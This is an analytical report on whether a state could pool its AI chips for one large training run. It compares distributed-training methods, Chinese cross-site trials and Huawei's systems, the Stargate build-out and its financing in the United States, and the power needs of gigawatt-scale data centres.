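A government that controlled every AI chip in the country would still have to get them to train the same model. Chips in a training run spend part of every step waiting for results from other chips, and they wait longer when the others are far away or slower. China has both problems. Purple Mountain Laboratories (2025), a research institute in Nanjing, calls the country's advanced hardware "few, mixed, scattered" in its white paper *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*.

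### What the chips send each other

Engineers split up the training of a large model in four main ways, and usually combine them.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the data. The groups then average their gradients, the numbers used to update the model's parameters. Each parameter has one gradient, so the exchange is as large as the model, but it happens only once per step.

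Pipeline parallelism splits the model into blocks of layers and gives each block to a different group of chips. Each group passes its results to the next, and then gradients travel back through the groups. Engineers split each batch of data into small pieces so that the groups can work on different pieces at the same time. Each group sends messages only to its neighbours, once per piece in each direction.

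Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside a single layer among chips. The chips must combine their partial results after every layer, for every piece of data, which can mean thousands of exchanges per training step. Purple Mountain Laboratories puts the acceptable delay at microseconds. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel through a kilometre of fibre, so this method can't work between cities and is usually used within one server.

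Expert parallelism splits up mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The experts are on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to the right chips and back at every layer that has experts. This method also needs very fast links and stays within a site.

That leaves data and pipeline parallelism for long distances. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose pipeline parallelism in *GeoPipe* because its messages are predictable and relatively infrequent. This works well for a small cluster, but the traffic grows with batch size. If a model with 72 billion parameters passes 8,192 numbers per token between layers and trains on batches of 60 million tokens, each pipeline boundary would carry about a terabyte in each direction at every step, while the whole model's gradients come to 0.14 terabytes. For a very large run,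 exchanging gradients, as data parallelism does, often means sending less data.

### Two cities and a trillion parameters

Suppose a state has 50,000 H100s in each of two cities 1,000 km apart, and wants to train a model with a trillion parameters on all of them. A fibre link between the cities carries 3.2 terabits per second (Tbps) in each direction. At 16 bits per gradient, one exchange takes:

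10^12 × 16 bits ÷ (3.2 × 10^12 bits per second) = 5 seconds

The light itself needs only 5 milliseconds to get there, so distance matters much less than the capacity of the link.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. With a batch of 60 million tokens, close to the largest that DeepSeek used for its V3 model, the work in one step takes:

6 × 10^12 × 6 × 10^7 ÷ (100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 9 seconds

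If the chips stop computing during each exchange, they wait 5 seconds for every 9 seconds of work, and a 100-day run takes 155 days. Over an ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second (Gbps) connection, each exchange would take 27 minutes and the run would take 48 years.

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, gets around this by exchanging less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to several hundred steps without contacting the others. It then works out how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange and sends that difference. The sites average the differences, apply the result to the shared model and start again from there. They can also round each number to 4 bits before sending it. For the example above, the results are:

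| How the sites exchange updates | Run length over 3.2 Tbps | Run length over 10 Gbps |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits | 155 days | 48 years |
| Every 500 steps, 16 bits | just over 100 days | 135 days |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits | just over 100 days | 109 days |

With DiLoCo, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model learns less from the same amount of computation. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If the loss keeps growing at that rate, 10,000 small sites would need six times the compute of a single large one. For two sites, the same curve gives a penalty of about 14%. This is less than the 55% of extra time in the example, but a state with a better link would train without DiLoCo.

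The rounding seems to do less harm. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated four sites that exchanged updates over 1,000 km of fibre, and found that 5 bits per number were enough on a small task. The sites could also miss 2% of the exchanges with little effect. But a few bits that set the scale for each block of numbers had to arrive intact. In one run, an error rate of one in a million on those bits ruined the training. The small task used a model with only 22,000 parameters, and the language models in the study trained only briefly, so how much rounding a frontier model tolerates late in training is still unknown.

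A rich state could lay more fibre between its sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical run on 3.7 million Nvidia chips at 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800 km ring of cable. The sites would exchange gradients at every step, about every 5 seconds, over links of 6,000 Tbps, each with 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Each exchange would take 0.22 seconds, adding at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings. However, the sites don't exist, and the plan assumes they would all use identical chips. Getting permits for thousands of kilometres of cable could also take longer than raising the money.

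### Runs that have crossed sites

American companies already train across buildings, but they publish little about it. According to Epoch AI, Google used data parallelism to split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several buildings close to one another. Nvidia has tested a similar method with a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft says it is linking its largest AI sites into a wide-area network so that it can split training among them.

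Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2–5 Gbps. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional methods over the same links. In simulations with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbps for ordinary data parallelism.

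The method can also keep training when hardware fails. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), each site runs at its own pace, and a central program merges the updates that have arrived, skipping sites that are broken or late. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, a chip failed about every half a minute. Conventional training did useful work 27% of the time, or 58% if it could continue without the broken part. With the chips split into eight independent groups, the new method did useful work 88% of the time.

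In both publications, the models scored about as well as conventionally trained ones. This doesn't rule out the compute penalty that Epoch AI describes, because losing a third of its training compute may lower a model's benchmark scores only slightly. The small scale of the tests is a bigger limitation. The largest model in the paper has 9 billion parameters, and the real experiments used thousands of chips rather than the million that were simulated.

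The largest published run over the ordinary internet is also small by frontier standards. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens with up to 20 participants at a time, most of whom contributed eight Nvidia B200s each. Anyone could join, and a scoring system rejected poor or dishonest contributions. Participants computed for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates over home-grade connections, so the chips were working 94.5% of the time. An earlier project, INTELLECT-1, reached 82% with 14 participants and a 10-billion-parameter model. These percentages are shares of time, whereas the utilisation in the training formula is a share of peak speed.

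Covenant-72B roughly matched Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. Lidin and colleagues caution that the two models also differ in data and training recipe. The run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a seven-hundredth of the compute in the 100-day example with 100,000 H100s. A state would have much faster links and would not need to guard against cheating participants, so it should be able to carry out a considerably larger run.

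Chinese organisations have concentrated on long optical links between existing data centres:

| Test | Hardware | Distance | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 64 Ascend 910Bs, three sites | 120 km | Steps about 9% faster than with standard scheduling |
| China Telecom and Huawei | 1,024 GPUs, two sites | 120 km | 3% loss |
| China Telecom | 1,024 GPUs, 177-billion-parameter model | 500 km of looped fibre | 1–3% loss |

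*Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the second result. The third comes from Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*, which relays China Telecom's own account. Dai and colleagues compared their scheduler with an older one over the same links, so their 9% figure doesn't measure how much slower training was across the three sites than it would be at one.

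The low losses are believable, but they were measured on small clusters. China Telecom's 3.2 Tbps link could carry all the gradients of a 177-billion-parameter model in about a second, while 1,024 chips would take much longer to process a large batch. A hundred times as many chips would process the same batch in a hundredth of the time but produce gradients of the same size, so the link's bandwidth has to grow with the cluster. None of these tests measured the losses on a much larger cluster.

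Broken links can also slow or stop training. In one of China Telecom's trials, the failure of a single wavelength of light on the cable cut computing efficiency by more than 40%, according to MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training*. An interruption of more than 100 milliseconds could stop the training, so the company built a system that reroutes traffic within 50 milliseconds.

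The boldest Chinese claim comes from Liu Yunjie, director of a 55,000 km optical network linking 40 cities. He told state media that the connected computing centres reach 98% of the efficiency of a single centre, Gizmodo reports. Tom's Hardware describes the network as an experimental research facility. The network's best-known demonstration was a transfer of 72 terabytes of data over 1,000 km, which is much easier than training a model across sites.

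Purple Mountain Laboratories reviewed the Chinese trials up to August 2025 and found that none had joined data centres belonging to different owners. This is the most important finding for a state that wants to combine several companies' chips. The trials had linked distant sites and mixed chip types, but engineers had set up most of them by hand. Each owner plans its own network, management software and billing, and all of these would have to work together before a joint run could start.

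### Chips from different makers

Mixing chips makes training harder even inside one building. If two chips share the work equally and one is twice as fast, the faster one spends half its time waiting. Engineers can give the faster chip twice as many layers or twice as much data, but chips also differ in memory, links and how they round numbers. They also need different software, including the libraries that send data between chips. In *智能算力服务研究报告*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a government research institute, lists mixed hardware across regions among the main constraints on the industry.

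Pipeline parallelism is the usual way to train one model on mixed chips, because each maker's chips can handle their own block of layers and only have to pass results to the next group. *HETHUB* (2024) did this with 768 accelerators, using one AMD chip for every five of another make. Links between the two makes ran at 25 Gbps, an eighth of the speed within each group.

*H2* (2025) went further, training a 100-billion-parameter model on more than 1,000 chips of four types. One type couldn't hold its share of the model without moving data to the server's main memory, which slowed it considerably. A national pool would probably have the same problem, because its oldest chips have the least memory. Those chips may contribute so little that it is better to leave them out.

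The best efficiency figures come from a simpler mixture of chips. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two kinds of Google TPU, with the slowest group running 18% behind the fastest before they added further random delays. The system did useful work 84% of the time when every group had to wait for all the others, and 100% of the time when the central program waited only briefly for slower groups, with similar test scores. But both kinds of TPU run Google's software, so the experiment tested differences in speed but not the harder problem of making Nvidia's and Huawei's systems work together.

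Purple Mountain Laboratories mentions a mixed-chip run across 1,500 km by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two state telecom carriers, and complains that companies announce such results without details. Even the published experiments involve only about a thousand chips. The chips from China's smaller makers total only about 200,000 H100e, so a government could put a lot of engineering effort into including them and gain very little.

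### Huawei's linked systems

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting many of them so closely that software can treat them as one large machine. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, links 384 Ascend 910C chips in 16 racks. Nvidia's comparable system, the NVL72, links 72 GPUs in a single rack. Each 910C provides about 0.8 H100e, so a CloudMatrix provides about 300 H100e on paper, nearly twice as much as an NVL72 with B200s. Epoch AI considers these systems the area where Huawei competes best with Nvidia.

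The value of this is clear from the older Ascend servers that Dai and colleagues used. A chip's share of the available bandwidth falls sharply with distance:

| Connection | Bandwidth per chip |
|---|---|
| Seven other chips in the same server | 1,400 Gbps in total |
| Other servers at the same site | 200 Gbps |
| Other sites, up to 120 km away | about 50 Gbps |

Tensor and expert parallelism need the fastest connections, so in servers like these they work well among only eight chips. A CloudMatrix has fast connections among 384 chips, so engineers can split a layer, or a large set of experts, among enough chips to make up for each one being weak. Data and pipeline parallelism can then use the slower connections between systems.

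The next version, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is much larger and can link up to 8,192 Ascend 950s, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. At half an H100 per chip, that is about 4,100 H100e, so a run equal to 100,000 H100s would take about 24 SuperPoDs. Other Chinese companies are also building linked systems. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that almost every major vendor at a Shanghai conference in July showed one, and that Sugon presented a cluster with 100,000 domestic chips.

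Software is a weakness for Huawei. A training program consists of many operations, each of which needs code tuned to the chip to keep its arithmetic units busy. Nvidia and its customers have refined Nvidia's software, CUDA, for nearly two decades. Epoch AI judges Huawei's equivalent, CANN, to be far less mature, and thinks Ascend chips probably deliver less in practice than their H100e figures suggest. A state that moved a lab from Nvidia to Huawei hardware would therefore lose more computing power than the H100e figures imply, at least until the lab had rewritten its code.

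### DeepSeek's attempt and later models

DeepSeek tried to make that move in 2025. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities had encouraged the company to train the successor to its R1 model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help with persistent technical problems, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. The change delayed the model. Industry insiders blamed unstable chips and slow connections as well as the software.

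This account rests on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek's chip shortage that year may have contributed to the delay. The episode is still the clearest known case of official pressure to use particular hardware for a frontier model, and the pressure didn't work. Switching chips was unusually hard for DeepSeek, however, because it had tuned its training code very closely to Nvidia's.

Other Chinese developers have had more success. China Telecom announced in 2024 that it had trained two models, with 115 billion and one trillion parameters, on tens of thousands of domestic chips, according to Silicon UK's *China Telecom Trains 1 Trillion-Parameter AI Model Using Domestic Chips*. It trained its newer TeleChat models, the largest of which also has more than a trillion parameters, entirely on Ascend chips. To do this, its engineers had to check the accuracy of individual operations and of the whole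 training process against other hardware. Alibaba's Qwen team is using T-Head's chips.

Chinese chips can train very large models, but the companies that have done this had time to adapt to one type of chip, and Alibaba designed its own. A national project that took over several labs' staff and told them to start training on Ascend within a month would be in DeepSeek's position, without time to adapt.

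### How much of a national stock could join one run

No government has tried this, so any estimate of the share of chips it could use is a judgement. An older Epoch AI study of how far training could grow by 2030 assumed that a company could gather 10–40% of the available chips or power for one distributed run, partly because rival companies would hold the rest. The Chinese state could overrule those rivals, but it would still have to work with small sites and incompatible chips. A tenth to a quarter of China's stock seems reasonable, using Ascend or Nvidia chips at a handful of the largest sites. That is 220,000 to 550,000 of the 2.2 million H100e that China plausibly had in mid-2026. In 100 days they could perform between 7 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP, or about a third less if eight sites had to rely on DiLoCo.

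The American stock is easier to combine, because the largest owners have big sites and large numbers of identical chips. The same study estimated that the best-equipped company could put about 26% of the country's AI data-centre capacity into one run. That would be about 3 million of the 11 or 12 million H100e running in the United States at the end of 2025, enough for 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* calculated that runs of up to three months become inefficient beyond 2 × 10^28 FLOP, because moving data starts to take longer than the arithmetic. This is probably not a hard limit, since Epoch AI's later plan for 23 sites is for a run more than twice that size.

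A state with a few months to spare could also move the servers into one building, which would solve the network problem if the building had enough electricity. Purple Mountain Laboratories expects developers of the largest models to do this where they can, and otherwise to use no more than three sites, with the same chips and preferably in the same city.

The chips left out of the main run would still be useful, because much of AI development doesn't need a single large cluster. Researchers run many experiments on a few hundred or a few thousand chips each, and a small site can handle one by itself. The work of serving models to users is even easier to spread across sites.

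Reinforcement learning could use much of the remaining hardware. In this stage of training, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and the training chips adjust the model to favour the better ones. The sites that generate the answers don't need to exchange data with one another. They need a new copy of the model from time to time, and can work with one that is two to five updates old. A trillion-parameter model at 16 bits takes 27 minutes to send over a 10 Gbps connection, and the answers sent back are only text. The AI company Prime Intellect used more than 800 scattered machines this way for INTELLECT-2, and the machines generating answers used four times as much compute as those doing the training.

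Generating text for later training works the same way, and both tasks depend more on fast memory than on arithmetic. This suits China's H20s, which have fast memory but weak arithmetic. They would add little to a conventional training run but could generate a lot of data for one.

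## Stargate and the private build-out in the United States

Private companies built the large, uniform sites that make American compute easier to combine. A few very profitable firms pay for the buildings and chips, AI labs sign contracts to use them, and the federal government does not allocate the chips. The best-known result is Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres.

### Stargate since January 2025

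OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, announced Stargate at the White House the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* described a new company that would invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank would be responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations. Oracle and MGX, an investment fund from Abu Dhabi, were the other initial shareholders.

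Construction for Stargate began before the company was formed. In mid-2025 Oracle's chief executive told investors that Stargate was not yet formed, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI and SoftBank disagreed over whether to use land controlled by SB Energy, a SoftBank affiliate. OpenAI nevertheless applied the Stargate name to sites in which SoftBank had no part, and contracted with Oracle for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. In practice, Stargate is now a name for leases with different builders and chip owners.

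OpenAI had promised to secure 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029, meaning to have them under contract. In April 2026 it announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed that mark, with 3 gigawatts added in 90 days. The same month, Oracle said that 200 megawatts were running at Abilene in Texas, the only Stargate site in operation.

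Abilene has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* traces its construction through satellite images, permits and company statements. Workers began clearing the land in May 2024, and the first of eight buildings opened in September 2025. Oracle said it had delivered six by 10 September 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by 1 November. The campus then had about 1.02 million H100e and 824 megawatts of computing equipment, at a cost of $31.2 billion.

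The other sites are still under construction or barely started. The table combines Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey from April, with newer estimates for Shackelford and New Mexico. The power figures cover the whole site, including cooling.

| Site | Planned power (GW) | Projected compute (H100e) | Chip owner | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | 1.0 million | Oracle | Probably complete, November 2026 |
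| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | 3.6 million | Oracle | Under construction, October 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | 5.1 million | Oracle | Under construction, September 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | 2.5 million | SoftBank | Under construction, April 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | 2.6 million | Oracle | Foundations, April 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | 2.9 million | Oracle | Foundations, April 2026 |
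| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | under 0.3 million | SoftBank | Some land cleared, April 2026 |

Abilene accounts for about an eighth of the planned power and an even smaller share of the compute, because the later sites will get more efficient chips. Epoch AI expects most of the other sites to be finished at the end of 2028. Plans can change after construction starts. OpenAI had intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjoining 900-megawatt project.

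If the whole finished Abilene campus worked on one training run for 100 days at 40% utilisation, it would perform about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is more than the 7 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP that seemed feasible for a run on the usable part of China's entire stock. Abilene's chips are all Nvidia Blackwells, with one owner and one user, so most of the problems of mixed hardware and rival operators don't arise. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5 there, when probably only two of the eight buildings were open.

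OpenAI has since added two larger projects. In July 2026 it announced a 3.2-gigawatt site in Georgia, at a reported cost of $30 billion (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*). In August it agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of computing equipment in Pike County, Ohio, nearly ten times the amount at Abilene. The first 800 megawatts should arrive in 2028 and the rest by 2032.

### What Washington contributed

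Stargate's $500 billion was to be private money. At the launch in 2025, Trump offered emergency declarations to speed up electricity production, according to Fierce Sensors. The federal role is clearest in the Ohio project, part of which stands on the grounds of a former government uranium enrichment plant.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) lists the public contribution. The department is making its land available, and a trade agreement with Japan provides $33.3 billion of Japanese money for 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired power. SB Energy, which will build and own the data centre, is spending $4.2 billion on transmission lines. In *Portsmouth Data Center*, an application for help with federal permits, SB Energy says it expects no federal financing for the data centre itself. It asks the government only to coordinate its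 application to the Army Corps of Engineers, which must approve work on the site.

The federal government supplied land, a trade deal and help with paperwork, but it did not order the chips or pay for them. OpenAI will be the site's customer. The Energy Department says the site could also support research on fusion, quantum computing and national security, but it did not reserve any machines for that research in its announcement.

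OpenAI (2026) describes a 20-year lease on the Ohio site, under which the company starts paying only as each part becomes available. Nvidia will invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and support its borrowing for the first 4.25 gigawatts. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus* adds that this support consists of residual value guarantees, capped at $105 billion. Such a guarantee normally pays out if an asset is worth less than an agreed amount. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's chips.

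In *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026), Axios expected the deal to revive fears of a "circular" bubble. Those fears are understandable, because Nvidia is helping to finance a building that will be full of its own chips, and the tenant, OpenAI, plans to pay from future revenue and new investment. If OpenAI's revenue disappoints, Nvidia could lose a large customer and owe money on the guarantee at the same time.

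### How labs gather chips they do not own

OpenAI's rented capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to an increase from roughly 100,000 H100e to 1.7 million, with 400,000 at the end of 2024. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

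Anthropic has followed the same route. At the end of 2025 it had about 500,000 H100e of Amazon's Trainium chips at one campus in Indiana, and it rented more Trainiums, Google TPUs and Nvidia chips elsewhere. In April 2026 it expanded its agreements with Amazon and Google by several gigawatts and added CoreWeave as a supplier. The labs also buy from much smaller firms. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the cloud company TensorWave agreed in November to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years.

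Most of these contracts are for capacity that does not exist yet, but Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from xAI with its 300,000 H100e already installed and running. To hand over such a site, the previous user stops its jobs and moves its data elsewhere, and the new user gets access to the machines and loads its own software and data. This can take weeks, whereas building a new site of that size usually takes years.

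Even newly delivered chips can be put to use quickly if a building is ready for them. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and by the end of the year it needed only weeks. Anthropic was also already using Nvidia chips, so it didn't have to rewrite its training code for an unfamiliar design, which DeepSeek had tried to do for Huawei's chips.

Speed seems to have been expensive. If the maximum of $15 billion a year paid for Colossus 1 alone, each H100e would cost:

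$15 billion ÷ 300,000 = $50,000 a year

The real price per H100e is lower, because the deal includes part of Colossus 2. But OpenAI paid $16 billion in 2025 for a fleet that averaged about a million H100e, or roughly $16,000 each, and Epoch AI also suspects that Anthropic paid a large premium. The deal also depended on xAI being willing to give up Colossus 1, which it could do because it was planning to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100e.

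### What the build-out costs

Four companies provide most of the money. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected their forecasts of capital spending for 2026 as they stood at the end of October:

| Company | Capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The $760 billion that Trivium China gives for American hyperscalers probably includes Oracle. Some of the money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and some of the increase reflects higher prices. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026) reports that Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its budget to more expensive memory chips.

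Until recently the companies could pay for nearly all of this out of what they earned. Epoch AI finds that capital spending now takes most of their operating profits. The investment bank Jefferies projected that capital spending would use 92% of their operating cash flow in 2026, up from 41% in 2023, according to New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports an Epoch AI analysis, which includes Oracle, that found spending growing by about 70% a year and cash flow by 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

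The companies have begun raising money from outside. Alphabet, Google's parent, raised $85 billion by issuing shares, and Amazon sold bonds. They are still profitable and could borrow much more, but investors are getting nervous. After its October results, Alphabet lost almost $500 billion in market value, a record fall, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026).

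OpenAI depends much more on other people's money. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes a private presentation that OpenAI prepared in July 2026 for a computing deal. The presentation put spending on compute and infrastructure at $856 billion from 2026 to 2030. OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion in cash over that period, even if annual revenue rose from $36 billion to $350 billion. Its cash needs are far smaller than its computing bill partly because partners such as Oracle and SB Energy pay for much of the construction and recover the cost through rent.

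### Chinese spending on the same terms

Beijing's 2 trillion yuan plan comes to about $60 billion a year, a twelfth of what the four American companies are spending. But the plan excludes spending by Alibaba, Tencent and other private firms, and The Next Web notes that data centres are cheaper to build in China. Chinese AI chips, though, are expensive for the computing power they provide.

If Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent together spend as much as the state, the total would be roughly $120 billion a year. The State Information Center's figure of 4 trillion yuan over five years works out to about the same amount, though it may include spending by private companies.

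The next step is to split the cost of a data centre between the building and the chips. OpenAI's Georgia site would cost $30 billion for 3.2 gigawatts, while Abilene cost slightly more for a much smaller campus. The Georgia figure therefore presumably leaves out the chips, and comparing the two suggests that the building and its power equipment make up about a third of the total. Suppose also that China builds for half the American price. At the prices used earlier for Huawei's and Nvidia's chips, a given amount of arithmetic costs at least three times as much on Huawei's. Relative to an American data centre, the cost is then:

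(1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × 3) ≈ 2.2

$120 billion in China would buy about as much training compute as $55 billion in the United States, less than 8% of the four companies' spending. Even if private spending in China were twice as high as assumed, the total would be only about 11% of the four companies' spending. Cheap construction hardly helps, because most of the money goes on chips. China would do better if its companies could buy Nvidia chips at normal prices, or if they wanted the hardware mainly for inference, where Huawei's memory bandwidth per dollar is competitive.

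The Chinese government has more control over how its smaller sum is spent, because most of it would be state money for sites run by state carriers. In the United States, the boards of a few companies decide where the money goes.

### What limits the money

Epoch AI argues that even if more compute makes better models, the returns are too uncertain for investors to put up trillions at once. Investors would rather pay for a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide about the next one. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. S&P Global (2026) found in March that analysts still could not link AI investment to appreciable returns, although demand for AI capacity exceeded supply.

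Larger projects also take longer, so investors have to wait longer for an answer. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year between planning and use:

| What the lab has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
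| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | about $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

By this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster that the growth trend would predict for about 2030 would be delayed to about 2035.

Abilene fits the table well. It cost $31.2 billion and took 29 months from land clearing to the last building, though OpenAI could use the first part after 16 months. The forecast of a slowdown has been less accurate so far. Epoch AI put the growth of OpenAI's computing budget at about 2.2-fold a year, but Brockman says it will triple in 2026. OpenAI avoided some of the delay by signing with many suppliers at once, several of which had already started building. Anthropic hardly had to wait at all under its Colossus deal, which costs billions of dollars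 a year, because xAI had already built the site.

AI labs can outgrow the world's supply of chips only while somebody else has chips to rent. OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two labs start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry could make chips. For the labs to keep quadrupling their compute, the world would have to more than double its AI spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

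The build-out already shows signs of strain. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. In Shackelford County, the first permit for the gas plant covered less than half of the power the campus needs. *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the state approved a larger one only on 19 November 2026, after pausing such approvals for two months. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, has said she would pause permits again.

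### Few firms, many claims

Private concentration might make it easier for a government to centralise compute. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so officials could reach most of it by contacting only those five. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep increasing their share, the number of important users will shrink as well. The companies have also already done the hardest engineering. A government that gained use of Abilene would have a million H100e of closely related chips on one campus, along with a lab that knows how to train on them.

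Although few companies own the chips, many others have claims on them. At Abilene, Crusoe built the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, partly to serve its own customers. In the spring of 2026, Google's cloud division had contracts for more than $460 billion of work it had not yet delivered, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans*. If the government took a large share of Google's chips, the company would have to break some of those contracts. A lab that lost access to its chips would also lose revenue it needs to pay rent to companies that have borrowed against the leases.

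The owners' strongest protection is that the government needs them to keep building. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, if a seizure frightened investors into stopping construction, the government would gain today's compute but give up about twice as much new compute over the following year. This is a strong reason not to take the chips by force for a long project, though it matters less in an emergency that lasts only a few months.

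Renting them would be cheap by comparison. At OpenAI's average price in 2025, a million H100e for 100 days would cost a little over $4 billion. Even at $50,000 a year per H100e, they would cost about $14 billion, or 2% of the four companies' spending in 2026. It would be harder to persuade a lab to pause work on its next model and stop serving some of its customers for three months while its competitors carried on. Anthropic rented from a company that had another large site to fall back on, but a government might have to offer a lab much more than the rent.

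## Electricity for very large sites in Inner Mongolia and the United States

A government that rents or buys a million H100e can use them only at sites where enough electricity is already connected. Many people who compare the two countries say that China is short of chips and the United States is short of power. Rui Ma, who runs the media company Tech Buzz China, told Fortune (2025) after a tour of Chinese AI sites that people there considered electricity for data centres a "solved problem". Whether that is right depends on how much power the chips need and how soon they need it.

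### What a gigawatt site needs

A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. High-voltage transmission lines usually bring the power to the site, where transformers in a substation lower the voltage. Smaller transformers near the buildings lower it again for the servers, and circuit breakers cut off any part that develops a fault. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, so pumps, fans and chillers have to run whenever the chips do.

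The site also needs permission to connect to the grid. The local utility or grid operator studies whether its lines and power stations can handle the extra load. For a very large site, it often has to build new lines or power stations first, which can take longer than building the data centre.

Few sites are this big. The 96 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks range from under 50 megawatts to more than a gigawatt. Together, their computing equipment can draw 15.1 gigawatts, or 19.6 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and the rest goes on buildings, land, labour, and electrical and cooling equipment.

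### From chips to megawatts

Epoch AI estimates a cluster's peak demand with this formula:

site power = number of chips × rated power × server overhead × PUE

The rated power is for the chip alone. Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, switches and storage around it, and Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.82, which it takes from Nvidia's specifications for an H100 server. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the whole site's power divided by the power of its computing equipment. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, so at a PUE of 1.15, which an efficient site can achieve, 100,000 of them need:

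100,000 × 700 W × 1.82 × 1.15 ≈ 147 megawatts

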